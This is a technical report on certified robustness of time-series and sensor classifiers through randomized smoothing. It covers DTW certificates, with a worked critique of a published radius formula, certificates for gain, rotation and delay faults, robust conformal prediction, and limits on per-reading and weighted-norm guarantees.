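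The envelopes make this condition stricter than necessary. For x = 0, 1, 1, 0 and w = 1, the lower envelope is 0 everywhere and the upper envelope is 1 everywhere, so every slack is 1 and R is 2. However, the only other series at DTW distance zero from x are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 0, both at Euclidean distance 1 from x.

The condition is demanding for sensor data, as the one-sample delay of the walking wave shows. For that wave and w = 1, R is about 3.4, so the radius of 1.163 from the accelerometer example gives no DTW certificate. With pA = 0.99, the noise level would have to exceed 1.47 m/s² to give one.

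Lemire's bound tightens Keogh's by adding a second pass with the two series swapped. For example, a flat line at zero fits between the envelopes of a series that alternates between +1 and −1 for 100 steps, so the Keogh bound is zero although the DTW distance is 10. The second pass raises the bound to 10. *Fortifying Time Series* lists tighter bounds as future work, but they cannot remove the main obstacle, which is that two series can be close under DTW and far apart in Euclidean distance. Reversing every sign in the alternating series amounts to delaying it by one step. The reversed series is 20 away in Euclidean distance but at most 2.83 away under DTW, so even an exact DTW calculation needs a Euclidean ball of radius 20 to certify a DTW radius above 2.83.

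### The published radius is too large

The following check of the formula, including the worked figures, is this reference's own calculation.

The proof in the paper's appendix constructs a series outside the ball that is meant to have the smallest Keogh bound. It moves every reading as far as the slack allows, then places all the remaining change on the reading with the most slack. The resulting series is outside the ball, but it doesn't usually have the smallest bound. Pushing a reading with slack Δ beyond its envelope by d adds 2Δd + d² to the squared Euclidean distance but only d² to the squared Keogh bound. Many small pushes therefore add more distance for the same bound than one large push.

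The correct minimum follows from the triangle inequality. Split the change from x to x′ into a part within the slacks and a part beyond them. The first part has norm at most R, and the norm of the second is at most the Keogh bound. The Euclidean distance is therefore at most R plus the Keogh bound, and for any series outside the ball the Keogh bound exceeds r − R. Changing every reading in proportion to its slack comes arbitrarily close to this value, so the method proves

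e = r − R.

Lemire published the same inequality in 2008 as a limit on how far the Keogh bound can fall below DTW. The printed formula gives r − R only when all the slack is at a single time step, and a larger radius otherwise.

For a counterexample, let x be the alternating series of 100 steps, with w = 1 and r = 25. Every slack is 2, so R = 20 and M = 2, and the printed e is √(4 + 625 − 400) − 2 = 13.13. Let x′ = −1.8x. Matching each reading with its neighbour leaves a difference of 0.8 at almost every step, so the DTW distance between x and x′ is about 8.9, well within e. But the Euclidean distance between them is 28, so x′ lies outside the ball of radius 25.

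A simple detector scores a window z by summing the products xᵢzᵢ and dividing by 10, and it raises an alarm when the score is above −16. The score is 10 at x and −18 at x′. Gaussian noise does not change the median of a linear score, so the smoothed detector raises an alarm at x but not at x′. Its true Euclidean radius at x is 26, so r = 25 is valid and the error comes entirely from converting it to DTW. The corrected radius of 5 does not include x′.

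A radius of 25 is far beyond what the paper's experiments could certify, but the same failure occurs at the experiments' settings. With 50 steps, a band of 4 and r = 1, an alternating series with R = 0.8 has a printed radius of 0.50 but a provable radius of only 0.20. Multiplying this series by −1.8 gives a series whose DTW distance from the original is at most 0.39 and whose Euclidean distance is 1.12.

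Both formulas are zero until r exceeds R, so correcting the error shrinks the radii but does not change the proportion of certified windows. The printed radius is between 1 and R/M times the provable one, and for 50 time steps R/M is at most √50, or about 7.1.

The appendix also generalises the method to other norms, using the largest ball around x that fits between the envelopes. At the highest reading of a window, x touches the upper envelope, so this ball always has radius zero and the DTW radius would equal the Euclidean one. This is wrong, because the series 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 are 1 apart in Euclidean distance but 0 apart under DTW. The expression r − R, with both quantities in the chosen norm, is valid.

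The theorem also has a smaller flaw, which affects windows with e = 0. Read literally, it still guarantees the same answer for all series at DTW distance zero. The proof assumes that the Keogh bound is always strictly below the DTW distance, which is false when that distance is zero. The experiments correctly count windows with e = 0 as uncertified.

### Which windows pass

*Fortifying Time Series* tests three detectors (COUTA, TimesNet and DeepSVDDTS) on eight data sets, including telemetry from NASA missions (SMAP and MSL), server measurements (SMD), water monitoring, credit-card transactions and two single-channel series (UCR-1 and UCR-2). By default, it uses windows of 50 time steps, w = 4, σ = 0.5 and 1,000 noisy copies, with a denoiser that cleans each copy before the detector scores it.

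The results below are a selection. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are real. The radii are as printed in the paper, before any correction.

| Data set | Detector | F1 without smoothing | F1 with smoothing | Certified windows | Mean radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | DeepSVDDTS | 0.512 | 0.513 | 99.46% | 0.189 |
| SMD | DeepSVDDTS | 0.725 | 0.733 | 93.94% | 0.255 |
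| UCR-1 | DeepSVDDTS | 0.813 | 0.984 | 74.89% | 0.351 |
| UCR-1 | TimesNet | 0.886 | 0.845 | 25.30% | 0.011 |
| MSL | COUTA | 0.911 | 0.706 | 55.92% | 0.057 |
| SMAP | COUTA | 0.794 | 0.961 | 51.06% | 0.037 |
| SWAN | TimesNet | 0.770 | 0.773 | 10.56% | 0.013 |
| Credit card | COUTA | 0.192 | 0.003 | 99.86% | 0.232 |

The water result looks best, with almost every window certified and no loss of accuracy. Its provable mean radius is between 0.027 and 0.189, depending on how evenly the slack is spread. After smoothing, the credit-card detector finds almost nothing, and its outputs are extremely stable.

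The slack depends only on the data, so differences between detectors on the same data set come from r. DeepSVDDTS usually certifies the most windows, which the researchers attribute to its better handling of noise. They attribute the weak results on SMAP and SWAN to the number of channels (25 and 38) and greater variation in the data, both of which increase R.

The certified proportion also falls with longer windows and wider bands. For COUTA on SMD, it drops from 94% with 10 time steps and w = 2 to 33% with 200 steps and w = 10. The researchers conclude that longer windows generally improve detection, but the smoothed detector's F1 falls from 0.671 at 10 steps to 0.440 at 200.

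The condition r > R also determines which windows can pass. With 1,000 copies at σ = 0.5, the certified Euclidean radius is at most 1.23. For a window of 50 time steps, the root-mean-square slack per step must then be below 0.17, or 0.035 per reading if 25 channels contribute equally. A window that meets this limit hardly changes within four steps, so warping hardly alters it, and the certificate is therefore available mainly for windows where timing errors matter least.

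### Radii above the sampling limit

Some of the paper's reported DTW radii are also larger than its method should allow. At σ = 0.5, r is at most 1.23, its value when all 1,000 copies agree and the error level is the paper's 0.001. Even under the printed formula, e can never exceed r, so no DTW radius should be above 1.23. But the paper reports maxima of 2.24, 2.32 and 2.35 for DeepSVDDTS on SWAN, SMD and MSL. At σ = 0.1 the limit is 0.25, but the reported maxima for COUTA reach 0.32 on SMAP, 0.43 on MSL and 0.47 on the water data.

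One possible cause is a counting error in the formula for estimating percentiles, which the paper takes from Chiang and colleagues. The q-th smallest of n noisy scores is an upper limit on a percentile if at most q − 1 scores fall below that percentile. The sum that gives the probability of this should run from 0 to q − 1, but both papers print it from 1 to q. If the sum is used as printed, the largest of 1,000 scores is accepted as an upper limit for practically any percentile, so a unanimous window could receive an arbitrarily large radius.

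The incorrect sum would have made little difference to Chiang and colleagues, who drew 2,000 copies and needed roughly the 92nd percentile, far from the extremes. It could explain the large radii in *Fortifying Time Series* only if the software also uses it, and the software may use the correct sum. The error in the DTW formula does not invalidate the certified proportions. However, if r was too large for some windows, a few may have wrongly passed the threshold R, which would make the proportions slightly too high.

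### Attacks outside the certified set

The researchers also ran the DTW-AR attack against COUTA with a DTW budget of 1.0. They compared their defence with an undefended detector and with the Euclidean method of Cohen and colleagues. The F1 scores were:

| Data set | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, attacked | Euclidean defence, attacked | DTW defence, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSL | 0.896 | 0.694 | 0.672 | 0.784 |
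| SMD | 0.575 | 0.253 | 0.392 | 0.464 |
| Water | 0.516 | 0.240 | 0.423 | 0.525 |
| UCR-1 | 0.682 | 0.084 | 0.761 | 0.948 |

The certificate gives no guarantee against these attacks. The paper gives the average certified radius as 0.5, but its results for COUTA on these four data sets at σ = 0.5 show averages between 0.057 and 0.177, and no radius above 0.534. The published attack also excludes only the most extreme pairings from its random alignments, so it can match readings more than four steps apart, and the certificate does not cover such matches at any radius.

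The DTW certificate also cannot explain the advantage over the Euclidean defence. The detector decides whether to raise an alarm before it computes the radius, and that decision is a majority vote when the percentile is set to the median. Given the same noise, denoiser and threshold, the two defences would return the same answer on every window. The gap on UCR-1, 0.948 against 0.761, must come from another difference in set-up, such as the denoiser or the use of mean scores in one defence and medians in the other.

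Much of the UCR-1 result was present before any attack, because smoothing alone had raised COUTA's F1 from 0.672 to 0.949. The attack therefore hardly lowered the smoothed detector's score. An unattacked score for the Euclidean defence would show whether it lost accuracy to the attack or started lower. On MSL, the DTW defence scored higher under attack (0.784) than in the main experiment, which had no attack (0.706). The undefended SMD score also differs by 0.1 between the two experiments. Variation of that size makes the advantages of 0.11 on MSL and 0.07 on SMD hard to interpret.

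Attacks beyond the certified radius can still show how a defence copes with one known method, provided they account for the noise, for example by averaging the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. Chiang and colleagues averaged over five copies per step. Their attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1 percentage points, even though they could certify very few detections. This suggests that either the certificate was conservative or the attack was too weak.

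Testing the DTW certificate itself requires attacking certified windows within its radius. A single window whose prediction changes there more often than the error level allows would refute the guarantee. The most informative attacks would target windows with evenly spread slack, at distances between r − R and the printed e, where the published theorem guarantees stability but the corrected one does not.

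## Gain, drift and timing: noise in the parameters of a transformation

DTW allows each reading its own timing error, but many real faults can be described by a single number, however many readings they change. A miscalibrated accelerometer multiplies all its readings by the same factor, and a clock that runs a tenth of a second late delays them all equally. An engineer can draw this number at random many times, apply each resulting fault to the window and take a majority vote over the base classifier's predictions, as in the offset certificate for tilt. The certified radius then bounds the size of the fault, whatever the Euclidean size of the change it causes.

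The sorting of sensor faults below and the worked figures on sensor data are original to this report.

### The radius in parameter space

Write ψ(x, β) for the window x after a transformation with parameter β, which may be one number or a list of numbers. The method requires that two applications add up:

ψ(ψ(x, a), b) = ψ(x, a + b) for all a and b.

The smoothed classifier draws β from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ and returns the most frequent answer of the base classifier f on ψ(x, β). Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer is the same for every ψ(x, γ) with

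‖γ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(pA).

The formula is the one Cohen and colleagues found for additive noise, and their theorem gives a short proof. For a fixed window x, F(β) = f(ψ(x, β)) is an ordinary classifier whose input is the parameter β. A noisy copy of the faulty window ψ(x, γ) is ψ(ψ(x, γ), β), which equals ψ(x, β + γ), so the base classifier f returns F(β + γ). Smoothing f at the original and faulty windows is therefore the same as smoothing F at 0 and γ, respectively. By their theorem applied to F, the two smoothed predictions agree when γ is shorter than the radius, regardless of the distance between the two windows.

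Gain is the simplest new case. Multiplying a window by 1.1 and then by 1.2 multiplies it by 1.32, so the logarithms of the gains add. If the noise on the logarithm has standard deviation 0.1 and pA = 0.99, the radius is 0.233 and the certificate covers every gain from e^(−0.233) ≈ 0.79 to e^(0.233) ≈ 1.26. On a channel aligned with gravity, which averages 9.8 m/s², a gain of 1.26 produces a perturbation of Euclidean norm at least 36, about 31 times the radius in the running example.

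Fischer and colleagues treat the same transformation as a change of volume, measured in decibels, and apply it to one-second recordings of 30 spoken commands. The certified range is about 2 decibels either way. They point out that storing the result in 16 bits introduces small rounding errors, so the gains no longer combine exactly. An accelerometer that hits the end of its range causes a worse error of the same kind, because lowering the gain afterwards does not restore the clipped peaks.

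*Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) proves certificates for noise applied directly to a multiplying parameter rather than to its logarithm. In its experiments with gamma correction, which raises each pixel's brightness to a power, the conventional noise distributions were not consistently the best.

### Which sensor faults add up

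| Fault | Parameter | Do two applications add up? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | Offset in each channel | Yes |
| Drift of a known shape | Size of the drift | Yes |
| Gain error | Logarithm of the gain | Yes |
| Rotation about a fixed axis | Angle | Yes |
| Circular delay by whole time steps | Number of steps | Yes |
| Delay by a fraction of a step, with linear interpolation | Delay | No |
| Gain and offset together | Log-gain and offset | No |
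| Non-uniform warping | Size of the warp | Not in general |

Drift can be treated like an offset once the engineer has fixed its shape. Suppose a channel drifts along a straight line, too low at the start of the window and too high at the end. With noise of 0.5 m/s² on the total rise and pA = 0.99, the certificate covers a rise of up to 1.163 m/s². A drift of that size has a Euclidean norm of about 4.8. The certificate does not cover a sensor that drifts unpredictably, because no single shape describes its drift.

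Rotation matters more for the phone in the pocket, because the offset certificate covers tilt only while the phone is still. A rotation multiplies the three readings at each time step by the same matrix, so it needs no interpolation. Turning the phone by 5° and then by 10° about the same axis turns it by 15°, whether or not the phone is moving. With noise of 10° and pA = 0.99, the certificate covers rotations of up to 23° about that axis. If the axis is horizontal, a 23° rotation produces a change of norm 56 in the gravity readings alone. The certificate doesn't extend to arbitrary reorientation, because the result of rotations about different axes depends on their order.

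A circular delay moves every reading later and puts the readings that fall off the end back at the beginning. Gaussian noise on the delay, rounded to whole steps, gives a valid certificate for whole-step delays. With a noise level of 2 steps and pA = 0.99, the radius is 4.65, which covers delays of up to 4 steps, or a fifth of a second. But a 200-step window has only 200 circular delays, so the engineer can run the base classifier on all of them and take the majority vote. This vote is the same for every circular delay of the window and has no sampling error.

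Real delays are not circular, because new readings enter at one end of the window. If the system keeps a longer recording, it can choose the window's start time at random instead. A delay then adds to the random shift in start time, and the theorem applies as before, provided the recording extends several noise levels beyond the certified range.

Some faults can share one certificate. A gain common to all three channels, a rotation about one axis and a circular delay have the same effect in any order, so their parameters add jointly. Fischer and colleagues prove the theorem for noise with any covariance matrix, which allows a different noise level for each parameter. With the three levels used above, the certificate covers every combination for which

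(log-gain / 0.1)² + (angle / 10°)² + (delay / 2)² < 5.41.

A gain of 1.1, a rotation of 10° and a delay of 3 steps give 4.16, so the certificate covers all three at once. The classifier has to reach pA = 0.99 with all three kinds of noise present, which is harder than reaching it with only one.

Gain and offset fail this test. Adding 0.5 m/s² and then applying a gain of 1.26 leaves an offset of 0.63 m/s², while applying the gain first leaves 0.5 m/s². Fischer and colleagues give rotation combined with translation as the corresponding example for images.

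Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, use a looser condition. They call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always equals applying it once with some parameter, which need not be the sum of the two original parameters. Their resolvable transformations include brightness, contrast and Gaussian blur, and for blur they find that exponential noise works better than Gaussian. To show why images need such certificates, they report that random brightness changes within ±40% reduced the accuracy of a leading ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%.

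### The error from interpolation

To delay a recording by half a step, a program has to estimate values between the readings. Linear interpolation does this by averaging each pair of neighbours. A spike 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, and after a second half-step delay it becomes 0, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25. A single full-step delay gives 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 instead. The two results are 0.61 apart in Euclidean distance, so the proof no longer holds.

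For circular delays, the worst such error is a quarter of the norm of the window's second differences, xᵢ − 2xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ₋₂. This is 0.245 for the walking wave of amplitude 1 m/s² and 20 samples per cycle, but 14.1 for a signal that alternates between +1 and −1, because the first half-step delay averages that signal to zero. Linear interpolation is therefore safe for slow movements but useless near the highest frequency the sensor can record. Shifting each frequency component separately avoids the error for circular delays, as long as the window contains nothing at that highest frequency.

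Non-uniform warping has a second source of error, since applying two warps in succession may not be the same as adding their parameters. If a warp displaces readings by up to 2 steps, following one sine wave over the window, applying it twice differs from doubling its displacement by at most about 0.06 of a step. The difference is larger for warps that vary faster, and the free alignments of DTW can't be described by a short list of parameters.

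Fischer and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring interpolation error. They smoothed classifiers over image rotations, computed the radius as if two successive rotations were equivalent to one rotation by the summed angle, and then tried random rotations within that radius. On CIFAR-10, the prediction changed for 14 of 30 images. Blacking out the corners, where rotation loses information, reduced this to 10. When they replaced the two successive rotations with a single one, no predictions changed, which confirms that interpolation was responsible.

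The uncorrected method still did well as a heuristic defence. Against an attacker who picks the worst of 100 random rotations within ±30°, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26% without smoothing and 85% with it.

Their fix adds a second layer of smoothing. The inner layer adds ordinary Gaussian noise to each transformed image and certifies a Euclidean radius. If that radius exceeds a bound E on the interpolation error, the inner classifier gives the same answer for two successive transformations as for one, so the outer layer can use the parameter theorem. If the bound fails with probability ρ, they subtract ρ from pA. For the walking wave, E = 0.245 requires the inner classifier to favour one class on only about 69% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5.

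The same construction covers small departures from the ideal fault. Rotations and circular delays preserve Euclidean lengths, so the guarantee extends to any window within E of a certified rotation or delay.

Nesting the two layers multiplies the number of network runs. For each ImageNet image, Fischer and colleagues drew 50 rotations and 2,500 noisy copies of each rotation, which required 125,000 runs and took about 100 seconds.

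### The original window and the received window

When the parameters of successive transformations add, a certificate at the received window also covers the original, as with the Euclidean ball, because applying the transformation with parameter −γ undoes a fault with parameter γ. When the transformation involves interpolation, no transformation exactly restores the original window, so this argument no longer holds.

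Fischer and colleagues therefore distinguish two guarantees. An individual guarantee means that the classifier would have given the same answer on the unknown original of the particular input it received. A distributional guarantee, obtained by certifying clean test images in advance, gives the share of future images on which the classifier should stay correct under every permitted transformation. Because this share is an average over images, it does not guarantee the answer for any particular one.

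The individual guarantee relies on computing a range for every pixel of the possible originals. This works on handwritten digits, where the smoothed classifier was correct on 82% of digits that an attacker had rotated by up to 10°, and the method could certify for 81% that the original had the same class. On ImageNet, the ranges were so wide that the estimated error was about 40, while the method can handle at most about 2.

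In their distributional results, Fischer and colleagues report 50% certified accuracy on Restricted ImageNet, a ten-class version, for rotations of up to 30°. They estimated the error bound for these large images from ten random rotations each, and they acknowledge that the certificate then formally holds only against random attacks. On the full ImageNet their best figure is 16%, while the method in *TSS* reaches 30.4%. Li and colleagues derive a rigorous bound on the interpolation error by dividing the range of angles into small intervals and bounding how fast the error can change within each. *GSmooth* (2022) describes both methods as limited to transformations with convenient mathematical properties and proposes a generalisation to cover others.

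A low-pass filter in a sensor raises the same issue without any interpolation. If the filter blurs the signal with a Gaussian, the variances of successive blurs add, so a certificate at the clean window covers blurred versions of it. But a variance cannot be negative, so blurring the received window further cannot restore the original.

### Prediction sets for an automotive classifier

In *Guaranteeing Robustness Against Real-World Perturbations In Time Series Classification*, Franco, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2024) generalise smoothing to arbitrary transformations and combine it with conformal prediction. They demonstrate the method on a classifier from an automotive application, with several types and strengths of perturbation typical of time series.

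Conformal prediction returns a set of classes that contains the true one with a stated probability, such as 90%. The engineer scores each window in a held-out calibration set, with a high score when the model gives the true class a low probability. With 999 calibration windows, the 900th smallest score becomes the threshold. The set for a new window contains every class whose score is at or below that threshold. The guarantee requires only that the new window comes from the same source as the calibration windows. The stated coverage is an average over all windows, so a classifier with 90% coverage overall could have 97% on walking and 70% on sitting.

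Conformal prediction assumes that calibration and test data come from the same source, and a sensor fault breaks that assumption. *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* restores coverage under Euclidean perturbations by smoothing the score with Gaussian noise, which limits how fast the score can change. If the score lies between 0 and 1, a perturbation of size r moves the smoothed score by at most r/σ after rescaling by Φ⁻¹, so raising the threshold by r/σ is enough. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains that the robust set for the altered input contains the true class whenever the ordinary set for the clean input does. The robust sets are larger, especially when the bound is loose. The coverage guarantee holds for the worst perturbation of size up to r, but only on average over inputs.

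The same bound holds for any transformation whose parameters add under composition. With log-gain noise of 0.1, protection against gains between 0.91 and 1.1 raises the rescaled threshold by 0.95. A threshold of 0.60 on the original scale becomes 0.89, so many more classes may enter the set.

For arbitrary transformations there is no such bound, as the rotated CIFAR-10 images show. An engineer can still apply random faults and count the classifier's answers, but without additivity or an error bound, the count measures only average performance over the sampled faults. A classifier that is right for 95% of those faults can still fail on the one that occurs in a particular car. The smoothing procedure can therefore be applied to any transformation, but a worst-case guarantee must be proved separately for each one.

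Franco and colleagues report that their method consistently resisted perturbations better than standard conformal predictors while keeping accuracy high. This is encouraging, but standard predictors are an easy baseline because they offer no protection once a fault has changed the data. A model trained on the same perturbations and then calibrated as usual would be a harder baseline.

They also bound performance on new domains, calibrating the bound with differences between configurations in the training data. This may be the more useful result for a car maker, whose sensors and mountings change between models. A bound calibrated this way is reliable only for new configurations that resemble the recorded ones. If configurations are interchangeable draws from one population, a new one does worse than all k recorded ones with probability at most 1/(k + 1). At least 19 configurations are therefore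 needed to use the worst recorded result as a limit with 95% confidence, however many windows each one contributes.

Later applications to sensor data are scarce. The closest is a three-page paper by Marchante Arjona, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2025), *Class-Conditional Robust Conformal Prediction for Structured Perturbations*, on satellite-type images with several spectral channels. It addresses faults that are confined to particular channels, such as red or near-infrared, and affect some classes more than others. The method raises the threshold only for the classes the engineer considers critical, by an amount that depends on the class. The predictor checks every candidate class against that class's own threshold, so the method doesn't require the true class as an input. The engineer still has to estimate the strength of the fault from a noise model, and coverage fails if the estimate is too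 low.

### Removing the fault before classification

Some transformations can be handled without noise. Subtracting each channel's mean before classification removes an offset of any size, so the guarantee is exact and takes very little computation. Dividing by the standard deviation removes gain in the same way, and replacing the three channels with the length of the acceleration vector removes the effect of every rotation, including those about changing axes.

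The drawback is that these steps discard useful information. The channel means of a motionless phone give the direction of gravity, the main clue for telling sitting from standing. Subtracting the means turns the signals for both postures into flat lines at zero. The length of the acceleration vector doesn't separate them either, since it is about 9.8 m/s² for both. Dividing the mean-subtracted signal by its standard deviation scales the faint sensor noise of a seated person up to the same amplitude as a walk.

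Smoothing can certify a classifier against a tilt of a few degrees and still let it use the difference between a vertical and a horizontal phone. Exact removal is better when the transformation carries no information about the class at any size, as with an arbitrary start time in a steady walk.

The two approaches also combine well. The parameters of gain and offset together do not add when the transformations are composed, but subtracting the means removes the offset and leaves only the gain, whose logarithm does add. With pA = 0.99, log-gain noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the centred window then certifies every gain from 0.79 to 1.26 together with offsets of any size. Ordinary Gaussian noise on the centred window similarly covers any offset plus a remaining perturbation of Euclidean norm up to 1.163.

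### Learning the perturbation set

No formula describes how a recording changes when the phone moves from a tight pocket to a loose one. In *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, Wong and Kolter (2020) learn such changes from examples by training a conditional variational autoencoder, a pair of networks, on originals and their altered versions. The first network compresses each alteration into a code vector z, and the second, the decoder, rebuilds the altered version from the original and z. The learned perturbation set for an original contains everything the decoder produces from it using codes with norm up to a chosen limit.

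Codes are lists of numbers, so we can add Gaussian noise to them. For a fixed original x and decoder g, the map from z to f(g(x, z)) is an ordinary classifier, so the usual radius applies in code space. Wong and Kolter used their learned sets to certify robustness to common image corruptions and lighting changes.

The proof does not cover real alterations that the decoder cannot produce. Wong and Kolter define measures of how well a set fits perturbed data and prove that their construction satisfies them, but these measures depend on the examples collected. A decoder trained on recordings from phones in tight and loose trousers may never generate a recording from a phone in a coat pocket. It may also generate windows that no phone would record, or that belong to another activity, and the certificate then requires the classifier to ignore a real difference. An inner Euclidean layer like that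 of Fischer and colleagues can absorb small reconstruction errors if the engineer knows an upper bound on them for new data, not just their average on old data.

The received window is a problem here too, because the certificate starts from the original x, and applying the decoder to an already altered window does not in general add the two codes. Without this additivity, the guarantee is distributional.

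For sensor data, the training pairs may be the hardest part to obtain. A lighting study can photograph the same object under different lights, but a person can't repeat a step exactly, so volunteers would have to carry two synchronised phones at once, one in each position. The learned set would be specific to those positions and walkers.

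## Bounding each reading and weighting each channel

Learning a perturbation set requires paired recordings, and the certificates for gain or delay require a formula for the fault. An engineer may have neither and know only that each reading is within 0.1 m/s² of the true value. That tolerance bounds the l-infinity norm of the error, which is the largest change to any single reading. If a device combines sensors with different tolerances, a weighted norm is more suitable. The worked figures on sensor and traffic data in this section, and the counterexample for noise chosen separately for each input, are original to this report.

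### From a Euclidean radius to a limit per reading

If none of the n·T readings in a window changes by more than e, the Euclidean norm of the whole change is at most e·√(nT). It reaches that size when every reading changes by exactly e. A Euclidean certificate of radius R therefore covers all such errors as long as

e < R / √(nT).

For the accelerometer window, this gives the earlier figure of 0.0475 m/s². Covering errors of 0.1 m/s² at pA = 0.99 requires a noise level of 1.05 m/s².

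The ball also allows a change of 1.163 in a single reading, which the engineer did not ask for. Three groups showed in 2020, each under different assumptions, that giving this up by using noise of another shape raises the limit per reading by at most a constant factor as the number of readings grows.

### Why other noise gains so little

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise drawn independently for each of d readings from one symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. Their proof uses a base classifier that looks only at the sum of the readings, and an attacker who adds ε to each one. The sum moves by εd, but the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of only σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two most likely classes, no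 certificate can exceed

σ/(2√2·√d) · (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, this bound is 0.144 m/s² for 600 readings, about three times the Gaussian certificate. For a family that includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, a second bound stays within a constant factor of the Gaussian certificate even as p₁ approaches 1. The attack in the proof adds the same offset to every reading, which is an ordinary sensor fault.

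Uniform noise does much worse, although it seems the natural match for a bounded error. If the noise on each reading lies between −b and b, the certified error per reading cannot exceed 2b/d, whatever the class probabilities. At a standard deviation of 0.5, that is less than 0.003 m/s². The noisy copies of a window fill a box in d = 600 dimensions, and a tiny shift along every dimension leaves little overlap between the old box and the new one. In CIFAR-10 experiments, *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* also found that spherically symmetric noise certified more in the l-infinity norm than noise with box-shaped contours.

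Kumar and colleagues' general bound does not cover correlated noise, which could hide a common offset. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) allows any noise distribution that is the same around every input. If the guarantee must hold for every base classifier wherever the top class leads the runner-up by more than a gap g, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the readings. This is because the permitted set contains at least d/2 mutually perpendicular perturbations of length e√d, and the noise has to be large along each of them, whereas correlated noise that hides an offset leaves the other directions unprotected.

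Their theorem describes how the required noise grows with window size, but it gives only a weak bound for a window of 600 readings. For e = 0.1 m/s² and a gap of 0.5, it requires average noise of at least 0.12 m/s², while Gaussian smoothing needs 3.6 m/s². The theorem therefore does not rule out a better noise distribution for windows of this size.

Yang and colleagues also allow the noise to vary between inputs. They assume two classes and a certificate that uses only the probability of the top class. They also require the noise to keep distant inputs distinguishable, meaning that for any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier must give class probabilities that differ by at least ℓ. The radius certified at pA = ½ + s is then at most a constant times (s/ℓ)^(1/4)/√d, provided s/ℓ is below a second constant. The theorem does not give values for the constants, so it may not apply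 at confidence as high as pA = 0.99. The case of more than two classes is open in principle, but current certificates treat the top two classes separately, and the limit carries over to them.

They call the requirement on distant inputs very mild. In the l-infinity norm, however, two windows can be 1 apart when they differ in only one reading, and an activity classifier need not distinguish them. If the noise level on the accelerometer is 1.0 m/s², averages of four consecutive readings have noise of only 0.5 m/s² and keep about 94% of a once-a-second wave. A classifier using these averages could tolerate this noise level, which doubles the certified limit per reading to 0.095 m/s². The dimension limit is therefore less severe for slow signals than for data in which individual readings matter.

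### Using more than the class probability

A certificate can also use more information about the base classifier. Yang and colleagues mention an earlier method that computes many statistics of the classifier's output under noise, but it is 100 times slower than methods that use pA alone. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also measure the class probability under a second noise distribution. The second probability rules out some worst-case classifiers that are consistent with the first. Under assumptions they call mild, they prove that this method can certify a Euclidean radius that grows in proportion to √d. Dividing such a radius by √d would give a limit per reading that does not shrink as readings are added.

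Kumari and colleagues object that double sampling adds to an already large amount of computation. They make the same objection to certificates that use gradients of the smoothed classifier, and note that gradients improve the certificates only to a limited extent. For a phone that classifies a window every ten seconds, the amount of computation may matter more than the growth rate.

### Two sensors with different units

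A phone's gyroscope measures how fast the phone turns. Adding its three channels to the accelerometer's gives a window of 1,200 readings, half in m/s² and half in radians per second. Adding equal noise to every reading makes the certificate depend on the choice of units. With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, it covers a gyroscope change of norm 1.163 rad/s. If the software records degrees per second instead, the certificate covers only 1.163°/s for the same σ and pA, 57 times less.

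Noise with a covariance matrix Σ removes this dependence, because the certificate then weights changes by Σ⁻¹, as the corrected TSA-STAT certificate does for offsets. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof that a perturbation δ of the whole input changes Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability by at most the weighted length √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ). The top class therefore stays the same while that length is below Φ⁻¹(pA).

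The certified set is an ellipsoid, longest in the directions with the most noise. Suppose the engineer uses noise of 0.5 m/s² on the accelerometer and 0.05 rad/s on the gyroscope. With pA = 0.99, the certificate covers changes a and g to the two sensors when

‖a‖²/0.5² + ‖g‖²/0.05² < 5.41.

The certificate allows a change of up to 1.163 m/s² in the accelerometer alone or 0.116 rad/s in the gyroscope alone. Converting the gyroscope's readings and noise to degrees leaves the certified set unchanged. The same inequality also applies when each reading has its own tolerance. If every accelerometer reading is off by at most 0.04 m/s² and every gyroscope reading by at most 0.002 rad/s, the left-hand side is at most 4.80, so the certificate covers these errors.

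The ellipsoid covers some changes that moving the phone could not produce. If gravity shifts from one accelerometer axis to another, the gyroscope should register a turn, but the ellipsoid includes windows in which only one of the sensors changes. A fault in one sensor or tampering with its data link can still produce those windows, so the engineer may want to keep them.

### Noise shaped by frequency

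Eiras and colleagues prove their result for any valid covariance matrix but use diagonal ones for efficiency, which makes the noise independent in each input dimension. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) gives a general method for converting equal-noise certificates to unequal noise, and also focuses on independent dimensions. For signals, noise correlated over time is useful because it lets the engineer set the noise level separately at each frequency. The certificate then divides the squared size of the perturbation at each frequency by the noise variance there and sums the results.

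Delaying the walking wave by one sample adds another 1 Hz wave, of norm 3.13. Covering that with equal noise took a level of 1.35 m/s². A channel of 200 readings has only two independent components at exactly 1 Hz, a sine and a cosine. Noise of 1.5 on those two and 0.5 on the other 198 covers 1 Hz changes of norm up to 3.49 when pA = 0.99. This raises the root-mean-square noise per reading only from 0.50 to 0.52 m/s².

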